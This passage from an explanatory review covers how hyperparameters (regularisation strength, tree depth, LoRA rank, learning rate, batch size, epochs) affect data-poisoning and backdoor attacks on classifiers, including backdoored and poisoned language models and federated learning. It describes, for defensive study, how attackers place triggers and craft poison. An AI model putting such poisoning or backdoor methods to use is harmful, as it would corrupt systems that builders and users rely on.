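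The papers report most of these results as curves, but the 2020 paper gives a few figures in the text. Its network classified pictures as dogs or fish, using 512 training examples, 171 trusted examples and up to 85 poisoned ones. With a negligible penalty, the network's error reached 12% at 16.6% poisoning. With a learned λ, the error rose moderately and levelled off once poisoning reached about 10%.

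In the 2020 figures, tuning loses its advantage over a large fixed λ above a certain fraction of poison. In logistic regression, the learned λ had the lower false-negative rate (the share of one class that the model assigns to the other) up to about 2% poison on MNIST, 2.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 3% on the dog and fish pictures. Above those fractions, the two settings gave similar results. For false positives, the advantage lasted until about 15% on MNIST and 5% on Fashion-MNIST.

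A builder who knew that a large share of the data was malicious could therefore skip the tuning and set λ high. Tuning helps a builder who doesn't know this, because the validation set shows how large the penalty should be. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021), a workshop paper on logistic regression by Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, concludes that organisations using untrusted data should readjust their hyperparameters regularly.

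The 2023 study also repeated the malware experiment's consistency measurement with attacks that aimed only to raise error. The models' most important features still changed as poison increased. Regularisation slowed the change, and a large L2 penalty slowed it more than a large L1 penalty. The learned λ generally came out between no penalty and the large one, which isn't surprising because the builder chose it for low error rather than stable features.

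### Why λ rises and then levels off

The learned λ grew with the poisoning fraction and then stopped growing. The one-parameter model shows why it should rise: poison inflates the parameter, and a larger penalty is needed to shrink it back. After full training, w = ((1 + x)/2)/(1 + λ). With x = 3 and no penalty, w is 2, and λ = 1 brings it back to the correct value of 1. If the attacker raises x to 5, the builder needs λ = 2. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also found that poison increased the size of their classifiers' parameters unless a tuned penalty held them down.

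However, shrinking can't repair every kind of damage. If the attacker sets x to −1, the average of the two values is 0, so w is 0 at every λ. In a classifier with many parameters, poison can change the direction of the parameter vector as well as its length, but a stronger penalty mostly affects the length.

This suggests a reason for the plateau, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe but don't explain in detail. Once λ is large, raising it further scales all scores down together and hardly changes any predicted label. But the validation loss, which the builder uses to choose λ, keeps changing. As every score approaches zero, the logistic loss on each example approaches ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss from giving each class a probability of 50%. As long as the classifier still gets most validation examples right, a somewhat smaller penalty gives a lower loss, so the search does not select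 a larger λ.

### Stronger penalties in later layers

For the networks, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also tried a separate λ for each layer. As poison increased, λ at first rose faster for the second hidden layer and the output layer than for the first layer. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the first layer's λ began to rise faster at about 20% poison, and the values under the strongest attacks suggested that the poison affected the layers more evenly. They conclude that indiscriminate poison mainly changes the later layers until the attack becomes very strong, and that the builder's search therefore penalises those layers more.

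The conclusion is plausible, since the later layers turn features into a decision and the poisoned labels contradict that decision, but the learned values of λ are indirect evidence for it. These networks use leaky ReLU units, whose output doubles when their input doubles. If we ignore the constant offsets, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves every prediction unchanged. A penalty on one layer can therefore have much of the same effect as a penalty on another, and different combinations of λ can produce nearly the same classifier. Separate penalties also brought little practical benefit, as test errors were very similar to those with a single λ for the whole network.

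### When more trusted data help the attacker

A larger validation set normally gives better hyperparameters. To test whether this still holds when the attacker can read the set, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues varied its size for logistic regression and kept the sizes of the training and test sets fixed.

Without a regularisation penalty, the builder has nothing to tune, so only the attacker uses the validation set. In that case, a larger validation set made the attack more damaging on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but made little difference on Fashion-MNIST. When the set is small, the attacker's poison exploits the quirks of those particular pictures and does less harm on the test set.

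When λ is learned, both the builder and the attacker use the validation set. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, test error was lower when this set was smaller, while on CIFAR-10 it was lower when the set was larger. The builder uses the set to choose only λ, for which a few hundred examples may be enough, but the attacker uses it to choose 274,400 pixel values in each batch of MNIST poison, so extra examples can easily help the attacker more. Regularisation reduced the error at every validation set size tested, most clearly against strong attacks.

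An attacker who can't see the trusted set doesn't benefit when it grows, so the marketplace's engineers have good reason to keep theirs private. However, these experiments didn't compare a secret validation set with a known one.

### How far the result extends

In experiments on small models with two classes, tuning λ on trusted data greatly reduced the damage from the strongest indiscriminate attack the researchers could compute. This finding is fairly narrow. The networks had 25,393 parameters for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 198,785 for CIFAR-10, far fewer than a modern image classifier has. With many classes, an attacker can also choose which ones to confuse, and a single λ may suit some classes better than others.

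The poisoning fractions were also high. The smallest nonzero fraction tested was 7% in the 2023 study and 3.3% in the 2020 study, so the 2020 crossover points at 2% and 2.5% are interpolated between measurements at zero and 3.3%. At the marketplace dealer's 1%, an attack may reduce overall accuracy so little that the best λ hardly changes.

"Worst-case" describes what the attacker knows, and the attack itself may not be the worst possible. Finding the optimal poison is computationally intractable (strongly NP-hard), and gradient-based search finds only a local optimum. A more capable attacker might do more damage, especially one who could also choose the labels. The builder's search for λ has the same weakness. For heavily poisoned networks, the learned λ didn't quite match the large fixed one, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute this to the search settling on a poor value.

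Stability theory gives an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do, but the bound is too loose to be useful. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so κ², the bound on an input's squared norm, can be as large as 784. With logistic loss, λ = 0.2 and 7% poison, the bound on the change in loss is 2 × 784 × 0.07/0.2, or about 549. For comparison, a classifier that gives both classes equal probability has a loss of 0.69. The true worst case lies somewhere between the measured damage and the theoretical bound.

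The attacker's knowledge of the training data may matter little or a great deal, depending on the problem. Xiao and colleagues repeated their malware attack without access to the real training set, using 300 other files from the same source, and found no substantial difference. But *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that the difference is large for some feature-selection problems. In these problems, the Lasso correctly leaves out a feature that a few poisoned examples would bring in. An attacker who sees the dataset can find this feature, but one who doesn't has to guess, and with high probability the attack fails. For such problems, experiments with an all-knowing attacker greatly overstate the danger from one who can't see the data.

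The defence also depends entirely on the trusted data. If poison gets into the validation set, the λ that scores best on it may no longer be the one that limits the damage. A clean set must also resemble the inputs the classifier will receive, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that poor trusted data will limit the model's performance.

Tuning λ may not be the best use of trusted data, either. Five hundred clean pictures are enough to train a simple classifier that separates trousers from pullovers, but none of the four settings included a model trained on the trusted set alone. At 35% poison, such a model might do as well as the tuned classifier. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that more specialised methods could use the trusted examples differently, for instance by giving suspicious training points less weight. They chose regularisation because builders already use it and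 need no special expertise to tune it.

### Regularisation and outlier filters

Many builders would try to remove poisoned data before training, usually with a filter that discards unusual examples. Regularisation may interfere with this filtering. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report that in a 2018 study of linear SVMs, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang found cases where a stronger L2 penalty made outlier detectors less effective.

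This could happen, for example, with filters that flag examples with a high loss. Suppose a lightly regularised SVM gives honest examples a score of 1 on the correct side. Their hinge loss is 0, while a mislabelled example among them has a loss of 2 and is easy to spot. If a strong penalty shrinks all scores to a tenth of their size, the losses become 0.9 and 1.1. Given the variation in real data, the two would be hard to tell apart by their loss.

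Carnerero-Cano and colleagues reply that the two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the threat models differ. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang studied attackers who design poison to get past outlier detectors. The λ experiments had no filter, so the attacker could use any valid image, however odd, and the builder relied on a trusted validation set for protection. The reply is fair, and both findings can be true. But it leaves open what a builder who wants to use both a filter and a strong penalty should do, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues listed combinations with other defences as future work.

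The same researchers returned to detection in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, which deals with models that predict quantities. Its attacker balances raising the model's error against keeping the poisoned points inconspicuous. Several existing defences failed against this attack, and some left the model worse off than no defence. The researchers propose a filter called BayesClean, which checks each point against the model's uncertainty about its prediction and, unlike many earlier filters, doesn't require the poisoning fraction in advance. They report that it improves on earlier defences when the attack is stealthy and the number of poisoned points is significant.

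The study doesn't test whether the results on λ hold for larger classifiers, but its account of careful attackers is relevant to them. To avoid detection, these attackers often prefer many slightly altered points to a few extreme ones. An L2 penalty works best against a few extreme points, so spreading the poison to get past a filter may also weaken the protection from regularisation.

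## Are more complex models easier to poison?

The penalty λ controls a model's capacity, as do tree depth, kernel width and the number of trainable parameters. Capacity matters most for backdoors, because a backdoored classifier has to learn an exception for inputs that carry the trigger as well as the ordinary rule, and it can't do so without spare capacity.

Decision trees show this. A tree sorts a picture by applying yes-or-no tests to its features, and its depth is the largest number of tests that any picture goes through. Suppose the marketplace's training set contains 10,000 honest weapon pictures labelled "prohibited" and the dealer's 800 weapon pictures with the yellow sticker, labelled "allowed", and that one feature records whether a picture shows a weapon. A tree of depth 1 has only one test, and the best choice is to separate weapons from everything else. Most of the weapon pictures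 are labelled "prohibited", so the tree blocks them all, with or without the sticker. A tree of depth 2 can then test for the sticker and let every stickered weapon through. Both trees label ordinary pictures equally well, but the backdoor success rate rises from 0 to 100%.

### What a trigger costs a linear classifier

In a linear classifier, the weights needed to learn the exception increase the penalty. The labels are again +1 for "prohibited" and −1 for "allowed", and training minimises the average hinge loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖². A share p of the training set consists of pictures of weapons that carry the trigger and are labelled −1. The trigger sets m pixels to 1, and these pixels are 0 in every clean picture. Suppose also that the features outside the trigger give every weapon a score of +1 despite the penalty.

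For a stickered weapon to pass, the trigger must subtract more than 1 from its score. The cheapest way to subtract s is to spread the weight evenly over the trigger's pixels, which adds (λ/2)s²/m to the penalty. In return, the average loss falls by ps, until s reaches 2 and the poisoned examples have no loss left. The best value is therefore

s = pm/λ, up to a maximum of 2.

With 10% poison and a 3 × 3 patch, s is 0.9/λ, so the backdoor works when λ is below 0.9 and fails when it is above. A 6 × 6 patch has four times as many pixels, which raises the threshold to 3.6. With the 3 × 3 patch and only 1% poison, the threshold falls to 0.09. If the builder raises the penalty λ, an attacker can therefore offset the change with more poison or a larger trigger.

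The penalty also suppresses legitimate exceptions, as with the unusual garden tool. If 1% of the pictures showed toy guns that were identifiable as toys only by an orange tip the size of the sticker, a λ that stopped the sticker at 1% poison would also keep the model from learning to recognize the toys.

### Backdoor learning curves

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, proposed a way to measure how readily a model learns a backdoor, and a journal version (2024) followed. They add the poison gradually, by giving it a weight β in the training objective:

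w\*(β) minimises L(D_tr, w) + β · L(P_tr, w) + λΩ(w),

where D_tr is the clean training data and P_tr the poisoned examples. At β = 0 the model ignores the poison, and at β = 1 a poisoned example counts as much as a clean one. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs, scored against the attacker's label, as β goes from 0 to 1. A curve that drops early belongs to a model that learns the backdoor easily.

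The backdoor learning slope summarises the curve by its steepness at β = 0. By the reasoning behind the influence function, the derivative there is

∂L/∂β = −∇_w L · (∇²_w 𝓛)⁻¹ · ∇_β∇_w 𝓛,

where L is the loss on the triggered test inputs and 𝓛 the whole training objective. It adds up the influence of every poisoned training example on every triggered test input. Cinà and colleagues then rescale it to lie between −1 and 1:

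θ = −(2/π) · arctan(∂L/∂β).

A θ near 0 means the model hardly responds to the poison, and a θ near 1 means it learns the backdoor very fast.

In the linear example, weighting the poison by β changes s to βpm/λ, and the loss on a stickered weapon is 2 − s. With 10% poison and the 3 × 3 patch, the curves look like this:

| λ | Loss at β = 0 | Loss at β = 1 | ∂L/∂β at β = 0 | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
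| 0.09 | 2 | 0 | −10 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 2 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 0.06 |

At λ = 0.09, the loss already reaches zero at β = 0.2, when each poisoned picture counts only a fifth as much as a clean one.

For a model with a convex loss, the builder can compute the slope from the clean model, without retraining on poisoned data at every setting. But the calculation needs examples of the trigger, which a real attacker would keep secret.

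### Is there a setting that learns the task but not the backdoor?

Cinà and colleagues looked for such settings in linear SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. An RBF SVM compares a new input x with the training inputs through

k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²),

so γ determines how quickly a training example's effect fades with distance. At a squared distance of 100, the kernel is 0.95 for γ = 0.0005 but 0.37 for γ = 0.01. A large γ therefore means a narrow kernel, which can bend the decision boundary around small groups of examples.

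They used nine two-class tasks, three each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs), with 1,500 training and 500 test pictures per task. For CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, they trained the classifiers on features from AlexNet, an older image network. The poison normally made up 10% of the training data. The triggers were patches in a corner for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a faint pattern across the whole picture for Imagenette. The attack was meant to swap the two classes, which a linear classifier can't learn from one trigger, so each class had its own. A given patch adds the same amount to every score, so it can't push weapons towards "allowed" and also push garden tools towards "prohibited".

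In the journal version, λ took ten values from 0.0001 to 100, starting lower on Imagenette. For the RBF SVMs, they combined ten values of λ, from 0.1 to 100, with five of γ, which ran from 0.0005 to 0.05 on MNIST and lower on the photographs. (This λ is 1/C, for summed losses, so it looks larger than the λ in the linear example.)

The curves dropped faster when λ was small, γ was large or there was more poison. Across a wide range of settings, clean accuracy stayed high while the backdoor mostly failed. For RBF SVMs, these settings combined a large λ with a small γ, and λ mattered more. Judging by the 2021 experiments, choosing these settings can lower accuracy only slightly. Accuracy without a backdoor stayed above 90% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at every setting but one, with λ ranging from 0.001 to 10,000 for the linear classifiers and up to 10 for the RBF SVMs. The exception was an RBF SVM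 on MNIST with the largest λ and narrowest kernel tested, which reached 75%.

A larger or more visible trigger shrank the range of safe settings, which is consistent with the formula for s. A λ that protects a classifier against a 3 × 3 patch may therefore not protect it against a 6 × 6 one.

Cinà and colleagues also tracked the classifiers' parameters as β rose. The linear classifiers' weights grew, and images of a linear SVM's weights showed this growth in the corner where the trigger was placed. RBF SVMs with a small λ and a large γ learned the backdoor without their parameters growing, presumably because they already had enough capacity. This fits the explanation that a constrained model has to become more complex to learn the backdoor and that the penalty stops it from doing so.

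(Readers who consult the papers may be confused by one sentence that locates the safe range for linear classifiers at *weak* regularisation, and by captions that give a "low-complexity" SVM the smaller λ. Both contradict the curves and the conclusions. The likeliest explanation is a mix-up between λ and C.)

### Depth and width in neural networks

A similar comparison for neural networks is harder to interpret. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned two pre-trained image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on all ten Imagenette classes.

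| Poison | Epochs | ResNet-18: backdoor success | ResNet-50: backdoor success | ResNet-18: clean accuracy | ResNet-50: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% | 97.8% |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 80.7% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 94.4% | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 95.1% | 97.2% | 98.9% |

The larger network was easier to backdoor in every row, most clearly at 5% poison. It was also more accurate on clean inputs, so someone choosing between the two by validation score would have picked the more vulnerable one.

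The slope was much less informative here than for the simpler classifiers. The exact derivative is unstable in deep networks, so Cinà and colleagues estimated it by comparing the loss at β = 0 with the loss at a small β. Every estimate was so close to 1 that the slope could hardly be used to rank the settings. With 5% poison and ten epochs, for example, ResNet-18 had a slope of 0.9955 and a backdoor success rate of 41.6%. With 15% poison, the slope was the same, but the success rate was 88.0%.

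ResNet-50 has more layers than ResNet-18 and is also wider in places, and the two started from different pre-trained parameters. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of depth from that of width. There is little direct evidence on the effect of either one alone.

In an earlier study, *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared networks of different designs. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, NasNet and NasNet-Mobile (a small version of NasNet for phones) on CIFAR-10 and on 4,242 flower photographs in five classes. They replaced 10% of the pictures in one class, or about 2% of the flower data and 1% of CIFAR-10, with pictures from the other classes with a trigger added. The trigger was a black square in a fixed place, the same square in random places, a faint sine-wave pattern across the picture, or a "low-variance"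 pattern built from directions in which the dataset's pictures hardly differ.

| Data | Network | Fixed square | Random square | Sine | Low variance | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | 75% | 64% | 24% | 26% | 87–89% |
| Flowers | NasNet | 65% | 58% | 18% | 6% | 87% |
| Flowers | NasNet-Mobile | 33% | 15% | 14% | 12% | 81–83% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 74% | 61% | 90% | 55% | 69–74% |
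| CIFAR-10 | NasNet | 74% | 53% | 63% | 6% | 92–93% |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet-Mobile | 67% | 43% | 79% | 16% | 86–87% |

The trigger columns give backdoor success rates. On the flowers, the small network resisted three of the four triggers best, though it was less accurate. But size doesn't explain the rest of the table. ResNet-50 had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in all eight comparisons, although the standard large version of NasNet has more than three times as many parameters. ResNet-50 was also the least accurate network on CIFAR-10. The capacity that matters here is how easily a network can learn the backdoor as an exception alongside the main task, and parameter count is only a rough guide to that.

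The exception can also be easier or harder to learn. With the sine trigger on CIFAR-10, NasNet's backdoor success rate was 73% when the triggered pictures came from all the other classes, but 27% when the same number came from a single class. Truong and colleagues suggest that a network learns the trigger better when the trigger appears on many kinds of picture with the same label. The rule is arguably simpler in that case, because the network can label any picture with waves a truck, whether or not it shows a frog.

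Architecture also affected how much of the backdoor remained after fine-tuning on clean data. For the fixed square on flowers, fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 8% in ResNet-50 and from 33% to 5% in NasNet-Mobile, but only from 65% to 18% in NasNet.

These comparisons are confounded because the networks differed in training length as well as design. Truong and colleagues stopped training once validation accuracy had not improved for five epochs, which took about 15 epochs on average for ResNet-50, 17 for NasNet and 27 for NasNet-Mobile. The later ResNet results support the link between size and vulnerability within one family of networks, but they don't test it across families.

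### Not every regulariser helps

Regularisation can also act on something other than the size of the parameters. Truong and colleagues tested four techniques on ResNet-50 with the flower photographs and the fixed black square:

- Logit squeezing penalises large scores in the network's output.
- Contrastive loss pulls the internal representations of same-class pictures together and pushes those of different classes apart.
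- Soft nearest neighbours loss has a similar aim but weights pairs of pictures by how close they are.
- Manifold Mixup averages the internal representations of two pictures, along with their labels, and trains on the blend.

They trained 50 networks with each technique, ten for each target class, and another 50 with none of them. The soft nearest neighbours loss cut the average backdoor success rate from 82% to 51%, although results varied a lot between runs. Logit squeezing and contrastive loss lowered it less. All three techniques slightly reduced clean accuracy.

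Truong and colleagues state that some forms of regularisation can leave backdoor success unchanged or even raise it slightly. By elimination, they must mean the fourth technique, Manifold Mixup. It likely fails because blending doesn't break the link between trigger and label. If half of a blend comes from a triggered picture, half of its label is the attacker's, so the network still learns that more of the trigger means more of that label.

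These results show that a regulariser that doesn't reduce clean accuracy may also give no protection. Even with the best of the four techniques, the model gave half of the triggered pictures the attacker's label, a far higher share than Cinà and colleagues later found at the safest settings of their simpler classifiers. The experiments held the strength of each technique constant, so they don't show whether a stronger setting would have helped more.

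### Trees, forests and nearest neighbours

In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the builder sets k, the number of training examples that vote on each new input. A smaller k makes the model more complex. At k = 1, each training example alone determines the prediction for the inputs closest to it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) show in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that this vote provides a mathematical guarantee against poisoning without any added defence. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the guarantee was stronger than those of the best certified defences at the time.

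A larger k can make a nearest-neighbour classifier harder to poison. Each poisoned example can replace at most one honest vote among the nearest k with a wrong one, which shrinks the lead by two. If all k neighbours agree, the label survives any e poisoned examples as long as k is greater than 2e. One poisoned example can change the answer at k = 1, but at k = 11 it takes six. The same reasoning applies to backdoors if the honest data would give the triggered picture a clear majority.

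The engineers would need a very large k to guarantee safety from the marketplace's dealer. Against 800 poisoned pictures, k would have to be above 1,600 and the vote unanimous. With k that large, if the site had only 500 pictures of crossbows, most of the votes on a new crossbow would come from other kinds of product. But the dealer would probably find it hard to place all 800 pictures near one input, so a much smaller k may be safe in practice, even without a guarantee.

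*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019) describes Antidote, a tool that tries to prove that poisoning couldn't have changed a decision tree's answer. In the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, Antidote took 90 seconds to prove that the answer for one 7 would stay the same with up to 192 poisoned training examples. Checking this by brute force would have meant training on about 10⁴³² datasets.

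A proof for one digit doesn't establish how deep a tree should be, and there is little direct measurement of the effect of depth. The structure of a tree gives some reason to prefer shallow ones. A tree sorts each picture into a leaf and assigns it the majority label of the training pictures there. If 80,000 training pictures spread evenly over a tree of depth 1, each leaf holds 40,000 of them. At depth 10, there are 1,024 leaves with about 78 pictures each, so 40 bad labels in one leaf are enough to decide its answer. A deeper tree also has more room to include a test for the trigger.

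A random forest trains many trees, each on a random resample of the data, and combines their votes. Any one example is missing from about 37% of the resamples, so a single malicious picture reaches only some of the trees. But the dealer's 1% of the data will make up about 1% of every resample. If each tree is deep enough to learn the sticker rule from that share, adding more trees won't help, because they will learn it too. This suggests that limiting the depth of each tree would protect against a backdoor better than adding trees, though an experiment would be needed to confirm this.

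### Adaptation rank in language models

Builders of text classifiers now usually start from a pre-trained language model and fine-tune it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this cheaper by freezing each weight matrix W and learning only a correction to it,

ΔW = BA,

where A has r rows and B has r columns. The rank r is a hyperparameter that limits how complicated the correction can be. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has 1,048,576 entries. At rank 8, A and B together have 16,384, or 1.6% of that.

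Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, fine-tuned the language model BERT-large as a classifier on six two-class tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. One attack flipped labels at random, and the other appended a short string of punctuation to some texts and set their labels to 1.

LoRA resisted the backdoor better than full fine-tuning did, by up to 30% on some tasks, though the two were about equal on one. LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning against flipped labels. That gap was small for the film reviews and larger on two other tasks, and it widened as the share of flipped labels grew.

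Varying the rank from 4 to 512 gave the same trade-off. Higher ranks made the classifiers more vulnerable to the backdoor, while lower ranks made them more vulnerable to flipped labels. With flipped labels, accuracy on the film reviews was markedly worse at ranks below about 16. On clean training data, the rank made little difference, so ordinary tuning would give a builder no reason to prefer one rank over another.

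Their theory, which treats the network as infinitely wide, attributes the backdoor result to the input directions that A leaves out. At first, training can respond only to the part of a layer's input that A lets through. A random A of rank 8 captures on average 8/1,024, or 0.8%, of the squared length of a 1,024-dimensional input, while one of rank 512 captures half. A low rank also weakens the signal from the main task, but every example carries that signal, while only the poisoned examples carry the trigger.

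The theory also predicts that the variance of A's random starting values, another setting that builders rarely change, affects how well poisoning works. Liang and colleagues varied it from far below the usual value to six times that value. A smaller variance did make the backdoor less effective and the results steadier. Contrary to the theory, it made almost no difference to label flipping. They suggest that the theory fails there because A changes during training.

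Liang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00003 for low ranks but 0.000003 for high ranks and full fine-tuning, which is a serious weakness in the comparison. They tuned these rates to get stable results, which is reasonable, but the tenfold difference could account for part of the apparent effect of rank. They also ran experiments on generative language models, which produce text instead of a label, and report that their analysis extends to these models.

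A low rank may be a handicap when the backdoor is already in the model. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) studies what happens when builders download a language model with a hidden backdoor and fine-tune it on their own data. Ordinary LoRA and several of its variants left the backdoor largely in place, which the study attributes to insufficient forgetting. Its proposed fix, a regularised version called RoRA, kept clean accuracy high and backdoor success low over a broad range of ranks. RoRA was more sensitive to the factor that scales the correction. In one test with the rank fixed at 8, changing this factor raised the backdoor success rate to 69.2%. Liang and colleagues' results on rank therefore apply to poison in the fine-tuning data, and a builder shouldn't expect a low rank to clean a model that is already poisoned.

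### When a model is too simple

Label flipping hurt the low-rank models more, which is the reverse of the pattern for backdoors. A model with too little capacity may be unable to fit the bad examples as exceptions, so they distort the rule it applies to everything else.

This can happen in a classifier with only one parameter. Suppose it computes the score wx and chooses w by least squares. There are 100 weapons at x = 1 with the label +1 and 100 tools at x = −1 with the label −1. The attacker adds 21 points at x = 10 with the label −1. Then

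w = (200 − 210)/(200 + 2,100) = −0.004.

Because w is now negative, the classifier mislabels all 200 clean pictures. An L2 penalty doesn't help, since it only adds λ to the denominator and doesn't change the sign of w.

We now add a second feature that is 1 when x exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise. Without a penalty, the best weights are 1 for x and −11 for the new feature. The poisoned points then get a score of 10 − 11 = −1, exactly as labelled, and the extra parameter lets the classifier fit them while still labelling every honest picture correctly. A strong penalty undoes this because it discourages large weights such as −11. Once λ exceeds 420 (about 1.9 if the losses are averaged), w turns negative again and the classifier gets every honest picture wrong.

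The extra capacity helps here because the poison lies far from the honest data. But if the bad labels are scattered among the honest ones, a flexible model may memorise them. Suppose an attacker flips 20% of the labels at random in a nearest-neighbour classifier whose neighbours would otherwise all agree. At k = 1, the classifier gets 20% of its answers wrong. At k = 11, it is wrong only when at least six of the eleven neighbours have flipped labels, which happens about 1.2% of the time. The simpler model (k = 11) is safer in this case, although the same kind of attack hurt the low-rank language models.

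For indiscriminate attacks, the best capacity depends on the task and on where the poison lies. Liang and colleagues note that the weakness of low ranks may not be obvious when a model is far larger than its task requires. For backdoors, the evidence more consistently favours less capacity. Of the two studies that offer practical advice, Cinà and colleagues recommend as much regularisation as accuracy allows, and Liang and colleagues similarly recommend the lowest rank that still performs well enough.

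## How do learning rate, batch size and training length change a backdoor's success?

A penalty or a small network limits what a model can fit, while the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs control how it trains. Builders usually choose these three settings for speed and accuracy. The most detailed measurements of their effect on backdoors come from federated learning, where participants train a shared model. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) found that a backdoor is weaker when the honest participants use a higher learning rate, smaller batches and more epochs. There is less evidence from ordinary training on a single dataset, and it suggests the opposite effect for batch size.

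### Training without pooling the data

Suppose the marketplace's sellers refuse to let it copy their pictures. In federated learning, its server would send the current classifier to some of the sellers' computers, known as clients. Each client trains the classifier on its own pictures for a few epochs and returns the change in the parameters. The server averages these changes, giving more weight to clients with more data, adds the average to the model and starts another round. Google trains the word predictions of its Gboard keyboard this way. ("Horizontal" means that the clients hold different examples with the same kinds of features.)

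An attacker who controls a client can mislabel its pictures, choose its learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, and multiply its update before sending it. The server announces the honest clients' settings to everyone, so the attacker can adjust to them.

### Honest and malicious steps in one update

Lachnit and Karame simplify this to two groups of clients, with a share α of them malicious. If every client takes one step on all its data, a round changes the shared parameters θ to

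θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − (1 − α)η_b ∇F_b(θₜ₋₁) − αβη_b ∇F_m(θₜ₋₁).

A fraction α of the clients are malicious, and their learning rate is β times that of the honest clients. The attacker's loss is low when the backdoor works. If the gradients of the attacker's loss and the honest clients' loss are equal in size and opposite in direction, a round of training lowers the attacker's loss when αβ exceeds 1 − α. With 10% malicious clients, β must be above 9.

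The honest learning rate cancels out of that condition. It matters because real clients take many steps before they report back. Take a model with a single parameter θ, which the honest clients want at 0 and the attacker wants at 1. In each round, honest clients cover a fraction b of the distance to 0, and malicious clients cover a fraction m of the distance to 1. Over many rounds, θ settles at

αm / ((1 − α)b + αm).

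With the loss ½θ², each step by an honest client covers a fraction η_b of the remaining distance to the minimum. Two steps at a learning rate of 0.05 therefore cover about 10% of it. An attacker who controls 10% of the clients, each covering the full distance to its own goal (m = 1), then holds θ at 0.53. If the honest clients instead take two steps at 0.5, they cover 75% of the distance and θ falls to 0.13. If they take ten steps at 0.05, they cover 40% and θ falls to 0.22. In this model, a malicious client that has already reached its goal gains nothing from a higher learning rate or more epochs, so the honest clients' settings limit the attack. To exceed that limit, the attacker has to enlarge the updates artificially.

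The honest settings also determine how quickly the attack's effect fades after the attack stops. In the first case, θ takes about seven rounds to halve, while in the second it loses three quarters of its value in one round.

Lachnit and Karame simulated a slightly richer example, a tiny network that compares two numbers and has a backdoor in part of its input range. The attacker's loss rose with the honest learning rate and levelled off as β grew. Another reason they give for the effect is that large learning rates act as a regulariser and help a model generalise.

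### The federated experiments

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, divided unevenly among 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, to train ResNet20, a small image network. Ten clients took part in each round. After 1,000 honest rounds, the network had a clean accuracy of 86%. The malicious clients then attacked for 200 rounds, and honest training continued for another 4,000. The honest learning rate shrank by 0.1% per round, so a starting rate of 0.5 had fallen to about 0.18 when the attack began.

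They tested four recent attacks:

- A3FL keeps adjusting the trigger to anticipate how the shared model will change.
- Chameleon makes the model represent triggered pictures much as it represents pictures of the attacker's chosen class.
- DarkFed uses synthetic pictures, so the attacker needs no real data for the task.
- FCBA splits the trigger into pieces, trains different clients on different combinations of them, and enlarges the malicious updates.

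Lachnit and Karame tried several malicious settings for each honest one. The table shows the fall, in percentage points, in the highest backdoor success rate that any of these malicious settings achieved, averaged over the rounds of the attack.

| Change in the honest setting | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA | Cost in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 | little up to a rate of 0.2 |
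| Local epochs, 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 | under 3 (FCBA: up to 6.3) |
| Batch size, 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | see below | under 1 |
| Momentum, 0.8 to 0.99 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 26.8 | up to 24.8 |
| Weight decay, 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 9.9 | up to 2.4 (FCBA: up to 6.2) |

More epochs and smaller batches both give honest clients more steps per round, and neither reduced accuracy much. The learning rate is harder to raise without losing accuracy. A rate of 0.2 kept clean accuracy close to its level at 0.05 and made the network more resistant to the backdoor. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, raising the rate to 0.5 lowered accuracy by up to 20.8 points.

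Momentum adds a share μ of the previous step to the current one. When successive gradients point in the same direction, the steps grow to 1/(1 − μ) times their normal size, which is five times at μ = 0.8 and 100 times at μ = 0.99. Raising the momentum therefore works much like raising the learning rate, and 0.99 is too high for good accuracy. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, which in plain gradient descent is equivalent to an L2 penalty.

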